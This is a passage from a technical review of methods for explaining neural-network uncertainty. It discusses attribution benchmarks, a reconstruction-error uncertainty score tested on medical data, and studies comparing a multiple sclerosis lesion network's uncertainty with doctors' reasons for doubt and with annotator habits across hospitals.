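| Consistency by size (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Consistency by rank (higher is better) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Change between similar inputs (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
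| Entropy of the shares (lower is better) | 1.72 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| Rise in rank (higher is better) | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |

Sampled Shapley values have the best score for continuity and almost the worst possible score for consistency by rank. The entropy of their shares is 2.38, close to the maximum of 2.40 for 11 features, so all the features got nearly equal shares. Noise from random sampling probably hid the differences between them. This may explain both scores. Nearly equal shares change little from one input to the next and look similar in size from run to run, so even a useless explanation can score well on stability. But their order is arbitrary, which lowers consistency by rank.

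Schiller and colleagues measured the rise in rank by moving one feature at a time to four standard deviations above its mean and dividing the number of places it rose by its original rank. With 11 features, the average score would be 0.73 if the altered feature always moved to first place, −0.65 if the new order were random, and −2.02 if the altered feature always dropped to last. Integrated gradients and LRP therefore ranked the altered feature first almost every time, sampled Shapley values were close to random, and LIME almost always ranked it last.

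Feature flipping, the measure meant to test faithfulness, barely distinguished these methods. It was also unreliable on digits. Schiller and colleagues checked whether different attribution methods scored well and badly on the same inputs, and found a correlation of 0.82 for wine but only 0.04 for MNIST. They point out that replacing or blurring features can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, which may make the network uncertain for new reasons. The curve can then rise even if the attribution correctly identified the original cause.

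The two measures of conveyance were almost uncorrelated. One checks whether an extreme value receives a larger share, and the other compares the attribution with a mathematical approximation of how dropout's random changes should affect it. An attribution can pass one check and fail the other, so averaging them into a single ranking would hide which check it failed. The rankings come from only two datasets, with 100 inputs in each of five rounds, and Schiller and colleagues offer them as an illustration of the framework.

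### Uncertainty as reconstruction error

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, published in August 2026, avoids attributing an existing uncertainty score by defining one that is already a sum over features. It adds a decoder to a network that makes diagnoses. The network compresses a patient's record x into a short code and predicts the diagnosis from it, and the decoder tries to rebuild the record from the same code. The basic score is the total reconstruction error,

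σ_R = Σ |xʲ − x̂ʲ|,

where xʲ is feature j of the record and x̂ʲ is the rebuilt version. The idea is that a record unlike the training data will be hard both to rebuild and to diagnose. Each feature's error is its share of the uncertainty.

This score treats all features alike, even those that hardly matter for the diagnosis. An improved version, called egRUE, multiplies each error by a weight:

σ_e = Σ ωʲ · |xʲ − x̂ʲ|.

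The weight ωʲ is the feature's importance for the prediction, and the weights add up to one. If smoking and blood pressure both have an error of 0.5, but smoking has a weight of 0.6 and blood pressure 0.1, then smoking contributes 0.30 to the uncertainty and blood pressure contributes 0.05.

The researchers tested egRUE on records of lung and colorectal cancer, retinal scans and images of blood cells. When a wrong prediction was compared with a right one, egRUE gave the wrong one a higher uncertainty 84% of the time for lung cancer, 81% for colorectal cancer, 79% for the retinal scans and 93% for the blood cells. Plain predictive entropy came close on both cancer datasets, with 81% on each, although the researchers emphasise egRUE's large gains over deep ensembles. For colorectal cancer, entropy also correlated more strongly with the size of the model's errors (0.70 compared with 0.60).

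These results concern the total score, and there is less evidence for the individual shares. In one test, the researchers removed the features with the largest shares, trained a new model and measured its performance. On the colorectal data, models generally performed better when the removals were based on egRUE than on the basic score. The test helps identify which features the task doesn't require, but it provides less evidence about what made the original model uncertain because it examines a different model.

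Reconstruction error can also miss ambiguity. Suppose half the patients with a very common set of symptoms have a disease. The decoder could rebuild such a patient's record perfectly, giving it a score of zero, even though the patient is as likely to have the disease as not. The paper proves that the score bounds the prediction error from above and below, which would rule this out, but the proof assumes linear layers that can be inverted, and practical networks are rarely built that way.

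### Explanations that look right

The paper on egRUE describes a 71-year-old man who drank and smoked but had a good diet. The model wrongly predicted lung cancer, with an uncertainty of 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. An oncologist commented that a yes-or-no answer about smoking was insufficient and that doctors need to know how much he smokes. This is a sensible reason for doubt, but it came from the oncologist. The calculation showed only that the decoder reconstructed an important feature poorly, which might also have happened if the data had included the number of cigarettes.

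In a small user study, five medical experts looked at images of blood cells along with a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with 12 of 30 wrong predictions. They then saw egRUE's explanations and reported whether their confidence in the prediction had changed. The explanations helped when the model was right and sure, or wrong and unsure. When it was wrong and sure, the effect was mixed. In four of these cases, an expert became more confident in the wrong answer and said that the explanation agreed with their own sources of doubt. Four responses are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a match with people's own sources of doubt can make them trust a model when they shouldn't.

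A faithful explanation may look wrong because the model is flawed. Iversen and colleagues give the example of a feature for minority status that affects a model's uncertainty but not its prediction. An attribution that gives this feature a large share of the uncertainty may seem absurd to a doctor, but it reveals a possible bias that an explanation of the prediction would miss. If a hospital chose its attribution method by asking doctors which explanations made the most sense, it might reject the method that revealed this bias.

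Planted causes don't fully solve this problem, because the network may learn the wrong source of noise. Suppose the true answer is 3a plus noise with variance 1 + b², but the network has only learned to predict 2a. Its predictions are off by a on average, so the variance that minimises the loss is 1 + b² + a². At a = 2 and b = 3, this is 14, which is 13 above the baseline of 1. A faithful attribution gives 9 of those 13 units to b and 4 to a. Only b is correct according to the answer key, so this attribution scores 9/13, or 69%. A method that always chose b without examining the network would score 100%.

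Networks can easily make such mistakes. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, list several difficulties in training a network to predict both a mean and a variance, including overfitting of the variance. They propose fitting the variance afterward, on data the network has not seen. Li, Qiu and Shi, in *Anchoring Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that the usual estimates mix randomness in the data with errors in the model because they rely entirely on the model's outputs.

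This makes the best result of Iversen and colleagues ambiguous. Shapley values assigned 54% to 62% of the total attribution to the five noise features. The rest went to the other 70 features, which may be an error of the attribution method or may reflect a real dependence of the network's variance on them. Iversen and colleagues report that their networks were well calibrated and that the variance predicted the size of the errors, so the networks were probably not badly mistaken, but their variance could still have depended slightly on many irrelevant features.

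Their separate measure of faithfulness has a similar weakness. They added noise to the three features with the largest shares and checked whether the predicted variance became less correlated with the network's squared errors. On the aircraft data, the correlation fell by 0.17 for Shapley values and 0.03 for CLUE. On the small wine dataset, it hardly changed for any method. But if a network's variance depends heavily on a feature unrelated to its errors, adding noise to that feature would change the variance a lot and barely lower the correlation, so an attribution that correctly identified the feature would score poorly.

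Schiller and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their framework counts tests with planted causes as evidence of conveyance, not correctness, because these tests rely on prior knowledge of the data and ignore how the model works. Researchers could test correctness more directly by writing the model's formula themselves instead of training it. If the variance output is exactly 1 + b² + a², its true dependence on each feature is known, and an attribution that assigns no share to feature a is wrong whatever the data contain. For a trained network, researchers can at least change one feature at a time, within its usual range, and check whether the predicted variance changes.

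## Brain lesions: a network's uncertainty compared with doctors' reasons for doubt

Doctors who look for multiple sclerosis in brain scans can say what makes a case hard, for example that a lesion is tiny or lies on a boundary. Molchanova, Gordaliza and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation Beyond Prediction Errors*, compared such reasons with the features that predict a neural network's uncertainty on the same task. They report a strong correspondence, clearest for lesion size and shape and much weaker for image quality. However, one of the doctors' reasons for doubt is linked to lower uncertainty in the network.

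The manuscript has the journal name *Medical Image Analysis* on it, but PubMed and one of the authors' institutions list it only as a preprint, and no journal version seems to have appeared. A paper the same group published in May 2026 is a separate study.

### Why doctors disagree about cortical lesions

Multiple sclerosis affects more than two million people and causes brain damage that appears on magnetic resonance scans as small spots called lesions. Lesions in the white matter, the brain's inner wiring, also occur in many other diseases, but those in the cortex, the thin outer layer of grey matter, are much more specific to multiple sclerosis. The diagnostic criteria have included cortical lesions since 2017, so even one confirmed cortical lesion can affect a diagnosis.

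These lesions are hard to find because some cover only a few voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. An intracortical lesion lies wholly inside the cortex, a leukocortical lesion extends from the cortex into the white matter, and a subpial lesion forms a thin band along the brain's surface. A juxtacortical lesion touches the cortex but stays in the white matter, so it does not count as cortical. A voxel at the boundary can contain both cortex and white matter, and telling a leukocortical lesion from a juxtacortical one may depend on a few such voxels.

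Experts often disagree as a result. Molchanova, Cagol and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Uncertainty*, the pilot for the 2025 study, cite Cohen's kappa values between 0.4 and 0.6 for cortical lesions. Kappa is 0 if two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

In *A comparative study of deep learning for cortical lesion MRI segmentation* (2026), Molchanova, Cagol and colleagues showed two experts 109 spots that a network had marked as cortical lesions but the original annotators had not. One expert classified 27% as cortical lesions and 62% as white matter lesions, while the other classified 50% as cortical and 22% as white matter. Many of the network's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the annotations.

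### Five networks and one score per lesion

The main data come from 163 patients at the University Hospital Basel, all scanned with the same protocol at a resolution of one millimetre. A neurologist and another doctor, each with five years' experience with such scans, agreed on the outlines of 1,227 cortical lesions. Molchanova and colleagues used 109 patients for training, 13 for validation and 41 for testing. They also studied 43 patients from Lausanne, for whom both the network and the explanation of its uncertainty performed worse.

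The network's task is segmentation, or deciding whether each voxel belongs to a lesion. The researchers trained an ensemble of five networks with nnU-Net, a widely used framework that adapts many of its settings to the dataset. They averaged the five networks' probabilities, applied a threshold, and counted each connected group of voxels above the threshold as one lesion. In the average test patient, the ensemble found 78% of the annotated lesions, and 76% of the lesions it marked overlapped with an annotated one.

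An ensemble can assign an uncertainty to each voxel, but high values tend to appear along the border of every lesion. Doctors make decisions about whole lesions. *Structural-Based Uncertainty in Deep Learning Across Anatomical Scales* (2023), earlier work by the same group, compared uncertainty measures for white matter lesions in 444 patients. Measures of disagreement about whole structures captured the model's errors better than averages of voxel uncertainty.

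The 2025 study therefore uses lesion structural uncertainty (LSU). If L is a lesion in the final map and Lₖ is the version of it that network k produces,

LSU = 1 − (1/K) Σ IoU(L, Lₖ),

where K is the number of networks. IoU, or intersection over union, is the shared part divided by the total extent, as in Wang and Vasconcelos's test on scenes, but counted in voxels. It is 1 if the versions are identical and 0 if a network missed the lesion. If the five overlaps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, their average is 0.6 and the LSU is 0.4.

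Five overlaps of 0.6 would also give a score of 0.4. In that case all the networks found the lesion but drew different borders, while in the earlier example one network missed it. A doctor would probably describe these as different doubts, one about where the lesion ends and the other about whether it exists, but the score is the same for both.

Small lesions get higher uncertainty scores partly because of geometry. Suppose a lesion is a cube three voxels wide, and each network's version is shifted by one voxel along one axis. The two cubes share 18 of the 36 voxels they cover together, so the LSU is 0.50. For a cube six voxels wide, the same shift leaves 180 of 252 voxels shared, and the LSU is 0.29. The smaller lesion gets a much higher score even though the networks place both borders equally precisely.

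### Explaining the score with 156 features

Molchanova and colleagues used 156 numbers to describe each lesion that the ensemble marked, and predicted the lesion's LSU from them. These features had names from the start, whereas Roberts and colleagues had to guess the meaning of the concepts they extracted from a network.

| Group | Number of features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and size | 14 | Volume, surface-to-volume ratio |
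| Intensity | 54 | Brightness of the lesion and of the tissue around it |
| Texture | 48 | How brightness varies between neighbouring voxels |
| Location | 19 | Share of the lesion in grey matter, lobe of the brain |
| Novelty | 2 | Distance from the lesions in the training data |
| Image quality | 13 | Signal-to-noise ratio |
| Patient | 5 | Age, sex, disability score |
| Segmentation quality | 1 | Overlap with the annotated lesion |

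The researchers put all features on a common scale and fitted an elastic net, a form of linear regression. It predicts the uncertainty of lesion i as b₀ + Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j. Apart from constant factors, it chooses the weights b to minimise

Σ wᵢ (uᵢ − b₀ − Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [ρ Σ |bⱼ| + (1 − ρ) Σ bⱼ²],

where uᵢ is the lesion's LSU and wᵢ gives uncertain lesions more influence. The second part penalises large weights, and λ controls how strongly. The absolute values push many weights to exactly zero, and the squares help to keep the weights stable when features overlap, as volume and diameter do. A positive weight means that uncertainty tends to rise with the feature, and a larger weight means a stronger link.

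They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in uncertainty that the regression accounts for. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. They fitted the regression to four fifths of the lesions, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing. They did this separately for the training patients and the test patients, so the results for the test patients come from a regression fitted to those patients.

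| Features used | R², training patients | R², test patients |
|---|---|---|
| All 156 | 0.571 | 0.465 |
| All except segmentation quality | 0.568 | 0.414 |
| All except whole-patient features | 0.580 | 0.458 |
| Segmentation quality only | 0.237 | 0.227 |

The usual check of an uncertainty score is whether it is high when the model is wrong. The LSU does reasonably well on this check, with a rank correlation of about 0.54 with segmentation error in both groups. But segmentation quality accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in uncertainty, and adding the other features more than doubles that share. Segmentation quality is also an odd explanation for uncertainty, because it measures how well the prediction turned out, which nobody knows until a person has outlined the lesion. A doctor could not give it as a reason for doubt. Without it, the remaining features account for 41% of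 the variation in the test patients.

A lesion's surface-to-volume ratio had a median correlation of 0.61 with uncertainty across the datasets, so on its own it would account for roughly 37% of the variation. This ratio is high for small lesions and for thin or irregular ones. The regression also linked higher uncertainty to less overlap with grey matter and, more weakly, to lesions unlike those in the training data. Texture, the lobe of the brain and patient data had little or no weight.

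The individual weights are less certain than the overall fit. The test patients had only 284 marked lesions, and many of the 156 features measure almost the same thing. If two features are nearly identical, the regression may give most of the weight to either one, so a low weight doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

### What the other half may contain

More than half of the variation in the test patients remains unexplained, probably in part because some relations aren't linear. Molchanova and colleagues suggest that the ensemble is uncertain both about lesions that barely touch the grey matter and about lesions entirely inside it. If the LSU were 0.5 when none of a lesion is in grey matter, 0.2 when half of it is, and 0.5 when all of it is, the best straight line through these points would be flat, and a linear regression would miss the relation.

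A random forest, which combines many decision trees, can represent such curves, but its R² was lower, at 0.504 for the training patients and 0.398 for the test patients. The researchers think it probably overfitted because there were so few lesions, so its lower R² doesn't rule out curved relations.

Other causes may be missing from the list. The features describe each lesion and its surroundings within four voxels, but not, for example, whether a nearby blood vessel resembles a lesion. Two of the experts who later answered the questionnaire said some parts of the brain were difficult, partly because lesions in the insula, a fold deep inside the cortex, can look like the fluid-filled spaces around vessels.

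Part of the LSU also comes from chance. In an ensemble of five networks, one network that happens to miss a lesion can raise the score by up to 0.2, and another five networks might all find it. Researchers could measure this effect by training a second ensemble. If the two ensembles' scores had a correlation of 0.7, about 30% of the variation would come from random differences in training, and no description of the lesions could explain it.

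The uncertainty left after accounting for all this could belong to the explainability gap, if the network responds to something no doctor would recognise as evidence. But the unexplained 53% is not an estimate of that gap. It includes chance and curved relations, which would make it too large, but excludes uncertainty explained by features few doctors would cite, such as the kurtosis of the surrounding brightness (a measure of how extreme the outlying values are). Molchanova and colleagues warn that unexplained uncertainty may carry no information and could mislead annotators or undermine their confidence.

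### Ensembles and dropout in the pilot

The 2024 pilot used data from 117 patients from Basel and a smaller segmentation network. Molchanova and colleagues calculated the LSU once from an ensemble of ten networks and once from ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout, then regressed it on shape, intensity, texture, location and segmentation quality. The table shows R² on 30 test patients.

| Features used | Deep ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
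|---|---|---|
| All | 0.632 | 0.494 |
| All except segmentation quality | 0.512 | 0.425 |
| Segmentation quality only | 0.431 | 0.261 |

The features explained the ensemble's uncertainty better than dropout's in every case. Molchanova and colleagues suggest that dropout's estimates may be noisier, and they treat R² as a sanity check on methods for estimating uncertainty. But a useless score can also have a high R². If a researcher defined uncertainty as one divided by a lesion's volume, a regression on that quantity would have an R² of 1, even though the score would contain no information about the network. The ensemble's uncertainty is also more closely linked to segmentation error, which is better evidence that it is more informative.

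The two methods also led to different explanations. Segmentation quality had the largest weight for the ensemble. For dropout, texture mattered more than segmentation quality, and location mattered more than it did for the ensemble. An explanation of a network's uncertainty therefore depends on how researchers estimate that uncertainty, even when the network's design and training data are the same.

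The findings also depend on which features a study includes. Uneven texture was strongly linked to higher uncertainty in the pilot but hardly mattered in the 2025 study. The pilot's two main texture measures came from families that the later study left out, partly because they are hard to interpret. Some measures in those families also tend to be higher for small regions, so their link to uncertainty may have reflected size. The pilot's R² of 0.632 is not directly comparable with the later study's 0.465 because the studies used different networks, numbers of ensemble members and ways of scoring the fit.

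In the pilot, one neurologist also looked at pictures of lesions with low and high uncertainty. The uncertain lesions were smaller and blended into their surroundings, and the neurologist thought annotators were likely to be less confident about them or miss them. The researchers therefore hypothesised that disagreement between annotators, or annotators' confidence, would explain the network's uncertainty better than segmentation error does.

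### The doctors' reasons, one by one

In the 2025 study, Molchanova and colleagues examined this hypothesis with a questionnaire. It asked five experts who annotate cortical lesions what makes them less confident or makes the lesions harder to see. One was a neuroscientist with three years' experience, and the others were neurologists with six to twenty years. The experts chose from a list of factors in five categories and could reject factors or add their own.

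| Reason for doubt | Experts who named it | Link with the network's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Small lesion | 4 of 5 | Strong |
| Subpial lesion | 4 of 5 | Strong for thin shapes |
| Low contrast with surroundings | 4 of 5 | Indirect, through intensity |
| Low resolution | 4 of 5 | Untested within the Basel data |
| Unclear involvement of the cortex | Most | Present but weak |
| Lesion entirely inside the cortex | Most | Possible, but hidden by the linear fit |
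| Artefacts and blur | Most | Little in most fits |
| Bright or uneven interior | Some | Opposite direction |
| Insula or temporal lobes | 2 of 5 | Little |
| Patient's characteristics | None | Little |

The agreement is best for size and shape, but one feature, the surface-to-volume ratio, combines two of the doctors' reasons for doubt, small size and thinness. A cube three voxels wide has a ratio of 2. A sheet one voxel thick and nine voxels long and wide has a ratio of 2.4, although its volume is three times as large. The weight of this feature therefore can't show whether the network is uncertain about small lesions, thin ones or both. The other shape features suggest both, since uncertainty in the test patients tended to be lower for rounder lesions and those with larger diameters. The agreement on size also comes partly from the geometry of the overlap measure, which penalises small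 lesions even if the networks place their borders as precisely as those of large ones.

Involvement of the cortex is linked to both the experts' doubt and the network's uncertainty, but the details match only partly. In the regression, uncertainty falls as more of the lesion lies in grey matter. This fits the experts' difficulty with lesions that may only touch the cortex. It doesn't fit their difficulty with intracortical lesions, which lie entirely in grey matter and so should be among the least uncertain if the relation is linear. Molchanova and colleagues propose a curved relation, which would fit both reasons. The correlation between grey matter overlap and uncertainty was only −0.07 in the training patients and −0.21 in the test patients. A curved relation might produce such weak correlations, but so might an irrelevant feature.

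Lesions look dark on these scans, and healthy white matter looks bright. The network was less uncertain about lesions that contained some bright voxels or a wide range of brightness, whereas experts named high or uneven brightness inside a lesion as a reason for doubt. The researchers count brightness as a point of agreement because it was relevant to both, but it is a mismatch because it was linked to more doubt in the experts and less uncertainty in the network. The neurologist in the pilot suggested that the bright voxels may belong to neighbouring white matter, which makes a dark lesion stand out and can help confirm that it reaches the cortex. If so, brightness is also a proxy for contrast and location, and we may learn little about uneven lesions themselves from its link to uncertainty.

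The doctors' reasons for doubt and the network's uncertainty differ most clearly on image quality. Four experts named low resolution, and most named artefacts and blur, but the measures of image quality had noticeable weight only in the regression for the Basel test patients. Even there, removing all the whole-patient features, including image quality, lowered R² only from 0.465 to 0.458, an insignificant change.

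Scan quality may still affect the network's uncertainty. All the Basel scans had the same resolution, so resolution could not explain why one lesion was more uncertain than another. The hospital also followed a standard protocol for a clinical trial, which probably kept the worst scans out. The quality measures describe a whole brain or a whole type of tissue, so every lesion in a scan gets the same value, whereas a doctor may be thinking of a streak that crosses one lesion. Researchers could test this directly by blurring good scans and checking whether the LSU rises.

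The agreement on patients' characteristics means little. None of the five experts cited them, but all said they do not consult such information before annotating. The network did not receive it either, so age or disability could affect its uncertainty only through visible differences in the scan.

### How far the alignment goes

Molchanova and colleagues conclude that the network's uncertainty aligns with the annotators' uncertainty. They compared a general list of features that predict the LSU with a general list of things that experts find difficult. This does not show that the network and the experts are uncertain about the same lesions. An expert may say that small lesions are hard but feel sure about most of them because they have good contrast, while the network may be uncertain about nearly all of them. The pilot's hypothesis that annotators' confidence would explain the LSU better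 than segmentation error also remains untested, because no expert rated their confidence in judging any lesion with an LSU.

With only five respondents, if four name a reason, the share of all such experts who would name it could plausibly lie anywhere between 28% and 99%. The questionnaire also offered factors that the researchers had drawn partly from their own earlier work, which had already linked uncertainty to small size, irregular shape and intensity. They then compared the answers with features they had chosen for their clinical relevance. Some overlap was therefore likely. The experts could add their own reasons, but they did so only for locations in the brain.

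The comparison leaves out lesions that the ensemble missed, because the LSU is defined only for lesions in the final map. In the average test patient, the ensemble missed 22% of the annotated lesions. These may include the lesions that people doubt most. In the 2026 study, Molchanova and colleagues asked two experts to classify individual spots in scans from another hospital and rate their confidence on a five-point scale. The spots included 50 cortical lesions that the network had missed and 50 that it had found. Both experts were significantly less confident about the missed ones. They also judged that between 41% and 62% of the missed lesions were not multiple sclerosis lesions, although the original annotators had marked them as multiple sclerosis.

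The experts in the 2026 study also gave reasons for each case in which they were less confident. Small size and unclear involvement of the cortex were again common, so judgements of actual lesions support the questionnaire's results. Another common reason was that the experts needed a different type of scan. None of the 156 features could have captured this, because a lesion's appearance on one scan does not show how much another scan would help. The study did not compare the experts' ratings with the network's uncertainty for each lesion. That direct test would require experts to rate every lesion that the ensemble marked, and researchers to check whether the experts' confidence still predicts the LSU among lesions of similar size.

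As with photographs, even a strong correlation between the network's uncertainty and doctors' doubt would not show that they have the same cause. Small and subpial lesions are hard to see, and subpial ones are probably also rare in the training data. A doctor may be unsure because the lesion is faint, and the network because it was trained on few examples. Molchanova and colleagues interpret the match with annotators as a sign that the ensemble's disagreement reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but they acknowledge that rare lesion types may also contribute. Training another ensemble on many more subpial lesions would help separate these explanations. If its uncertainty about such lesions were much lower than the first ensemble's, rarity was probably the main cause.

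Both studies stress that their results are correlations. Editing scans would provide stronger evidence. For example, researchers could insert an artificial lesion of fixed size and brightness at several distances from the cortex and record how the LSU changes. They could also show the edited scans to doctors and ask when they begin to hesitate.

### When the annotator is a source of uncertainty

Doctors provide the reasons in this comparison, but doctors also draw the outlines that networks learn from. Their habits can therefore affect a network's uncertainty. Vincent, Gros and Cohen-Adad (2021), in *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty in medical imaging*, measured two such habits. An annotator's bias is

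bias = average over images of (n_annotator − n_consensus),

where n_annotator is the number of voxels the person marked and n_consensus is the number that at least half of all annotators marked. A positive bias means that the person draws generous outlines. Consistency is the standard deviation of the same difference, so it is low for someone who always exceeds the consensus by the same amount. If an annotator marks 120 and 140 voxels in two images where the consensus has 100, the bias is 30 and the consistency is 10.

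They used brain scans of 15 patients with multiple sclerosis, each annotated by seven people from three centres, and scans of 40 spinal cords, each annotated by four people from four centres. They trained a separate network on each person's outlines. To estimate uncertainty, they rotated, shifted and rescaled each scan, collected ten predictions, and calculated their entropy. Networks trained on more generous outlines were more uncertain. This bias accounted for 60% of the variation in uncertainty between networks for the brain scans and 93% for the spinal cord scans.

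Each network learned from only one person, so disagreement between annotators in the training data can't explain this. Vincent and colleagues suggest that cautious annotators mark only voxels that clearly consist of lesion tissue, which are easy to recognise, while generous annotators also mark mixed voxels at the edge, so networks trained on their outlines have to learn a less uniform category. Bias had almost no relation to how well each network reproduced its own annotator's outlines (R² = 0.07), so the networks seem to have learned the generous style about as well as the cautious one.

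The sample is small, with seven annotators in one dataset and four in the other. The seven are not fully independent, because annotators from the same centre had similar styles. Senior colleagues at each centre had trained them, which probably explains the similarity. A network trained on the majority vote of all seven annotators' outlines had 30% less uncertainty than the average for networks trained on single annotators. Combining annotators from only one centre brought no comparable reduction, presumably because their biases did not cancel out.

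Vincent and colleagues studied other tasks and another measure of uncertainty, so their numbers don't apply directly to the Basel study. But two people at one hospital drew the Basel outlines, and none of the 156 features describes how they worked. If they drew every lesion slightly too large, that could raise the ensemble's uncertainty overall without explaining why it differs between lesions. If they did this only where a lesion meets the white matter, the regression would attribute the extra uncertainty to location or brightness. An engineer might then try to improve how the network processes the cortex, when clearer instructions for the annotators would help more.

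Annotators' habits also make it harder to interpret a match between a network's uncertainty and people's doubts. If the annotators at a hospital are unsure about small lesions and mark them inconsistently, a network trained on their outlines may become uncertain about small lesions too. Its uncertainty would closely match the annotators' doubts, but it would have learned this uncertainty from the inconsistent labels, not from evidence in the scans. Training networks on the same scans with outlines from different hospitals would show how much the match depends on the annotators.

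## New hospitals and changed data: do explanations of uncertainty transfer?

Molchanova and colleagues trained their lesion network on patients from Basel and also tested it on scans from the university hospital in Lausanne. It performed far worse there, and its uncertainty was harder to explain. Features describing each lesion accounted for 47% of the variation in uncertainty among the Basel test patients, but only 31% in Lausanne, even after the researchers refitted the explanation to the Lausanne data.

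The data from the two hospitals differ in several ways at once. Lausanne used a different scanner model from the same manufacturer, with 32 receiver channels instead of 64 and slightly coarser voxels. Lesions are brighter in the Lausanne images, with a median intensity of 1,517 compared with 1,006 in Basel. All 43 Lausanne patients had relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, in which symptoms flare up and recede, while 40% of the Basel patients had progressive forms. A different pair of doctors annotated the Lausanne scans.

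| Measure | Basel test patients | Lausanne |
|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.617 | 0.318 |
| Annotated lesions that the network found | 78% | 38% |
| Marked lesions that overlapped an annotated one | 76% | 53% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty with segmentation error | 0.545 | 0.353 |
| R², all features | 0.465 | 0.309 |
| R², all except segmentation quality | 0.414 | 0.278 |
| R², segmentation quality only | 0.227 | −0.012 |

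The Dice score is twice the number of voxels that both the network and the annotators marked, divided by the number the network marked plus the number the annotators marked. It is 1 if the outlines coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A negative R² means the regression predicted uncertainty worse than always guessing the average would.

The R² values for Lausanne are less certain than those for Basel. Over ten runs with different random splits, the R² with all features had a standard deviation of 0.202 in Lausanne and 0.046 in Basel. Molchanova and colleagues attribute the wide spread to a single outlying run. If that run explains all of it, its R² must have been about −0.3 and the average of the other nine about 0.37. Without that run, the drop from Basel would be 0.09 instead of 0.16. The average size of the regression's errors varied little between runs, and it was still 17% larger in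 Lausanne than in Basel.

The researchers also report that the drop is statistically significant. Their test compares runs that all use the same lesions, so it shows that the drop does not depend on how they split the lesions for cross-validation, but it can't show that another 43 patients would produce the same result.

### Fitting a new explanation or keeping the old one

Researchers can refit an explanation at the second hospital, as in the table, or apply the old one unchanged. If small size makes a network unsure at the first hospital and blur does at the second, a regression refitted at each can predict the uncertainty there, provided the list of features includes both size and blur. The old regression would fail at the second hospital because it gives blur no weight. Researchers therefore need to apply the old regression unchanged to test whether the explanation transfers, since a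 good fit after refitting shows only that the list of features is still adequate.

Molchanova and colleagues ran both tests. A regression fitted to one group of lesions almost always predicted uncertainty less well in another group. The one exception was a regression that used only segmentation quality. When fitted to the Lausanne lesions, it predicted uncertainty better in Basel than in Lausanne, probably because quality is so weakly related to uncertainty in Lausanne that no weight would work well there. The explanations transferred better between Basel's training and test patients than between Basel and Lausanne.

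Part of the drop in performance occurs even without a change of hospital, since a newly fitted regression in Basel performed worse for patients the network had not trained on.

The researchers put the features on a common scale separately for each group, so a lesion with an intensity of 1,200 counts as fairly bright in Basel and fairly dark in Lausanne. This removes the general difference in brightness between the hospitals, which could otherwise distort the old regression's predictions, but it also makes the regression's average prediction the same for every group. If the network became more uncertain about every lesion in Lausanne, the old regression could not predict this. For example, if it predicted all the differences between lesions perfectly, but the uncertainties were 0.1 higher throughout and had a standard deviation of 0.2, its R² would be 1 − 0.1²/0.2², or 0.75, even though its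 weights were exactly right.

### Which features gained or lost weight

The surface-to-volume ratio, which is high for small and thin lesions, was important at both hospitals. Segmentation quality was less important in Lausanne, where its correlation with uncertainty was 35% lower than in Basel. The brightness of the tissue around a lesion was more important there. Together, the features describing this tissue were more important in Lausanne than the shape features or segmentation quality.

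Brighter surroundings usually mean that more of the lesion borders white matter, so these features may indicate whether a lesion reaches the cortex. If so, the same property may still have affected the network's uncertainty in Lausanne, and the regression may have measured it differently. Overlap with grey matter, a more direct measure of the same property, appeared in the explanations for both hospitals, but its correlation with uncertainty weakened from −0.21 in the Basel test patients to −0.04 in Lausanne.

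Novelty, the distance between a lesion and the lesions in the training data, had some weight in both Basel groups but was not among the leading features in Lausanne, even though lesions from another scanner should be less like the training data. If nearly all the lesions at a hospital are unlike the training data, novelty does not separate those the network is uncertain about from the rest.

As in Basel, single weights are weak evidence, because the regression had only 273 lesions and many overlapping features.

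### Do the uncertainty estimates themselves get worse?

An explanation may fit poorly because the uncertainty it describes has become less meaningful. If the five networks disagree mostly at random about scans from a new hospital, no description of the lesions can predict their disagreement well. Molchanova and colleagues suspect this partly explains the drop in Lausanne. They cite earlier findings, including those of Ovadia and colleagues (2019), that uncertainty estimates become less reliable under domain shift.

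The correlation between uncertainty and error fell from 0.545 to 0.353, which supports this. If the lesions were independent, a fall this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Lesions from the same patient are not independent, so the true probability is higher.

Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Explainability Through Uncertainty*, examined how different uncertainty estimates behave when the data change. They trained networks to predict whether students in an online course would earn a certificate, using the students' clicks and demographic data. The training data came from 2,000 students who took an MIT introduction to programming in autumn 2012. They tested the networks on other students in that course, students who took it the following spring, and students in a Harvard course on ancient Greek heroes. They compared a single ordinary network, Monte Carlo dropout, and an ensemble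 of ten networks.

| Test students | Single network | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same course, same term | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.5% |
| Same course, next term | 63.9% | 84.4% | 84.9% |
| Greek heroes | 27.9% | 45.1% | 31.0% |

All three methods did badly on the Greek course. The single network had the same accuracy in all ten runs, because it predicted the rarer outcome for everyone. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 72% of the students.

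The single network also became more confident as the students became less like those in its training data. Its entropy fell, and its uncertainty was exactly zero for many students in the Greek course. For dropout and the ensemble, aleatoric uncertainty also fell on that course, but epistemic uncertainty rose by more, so the total increased. A user who saw only the aleatoric part would have thought the new course was easier to predict.

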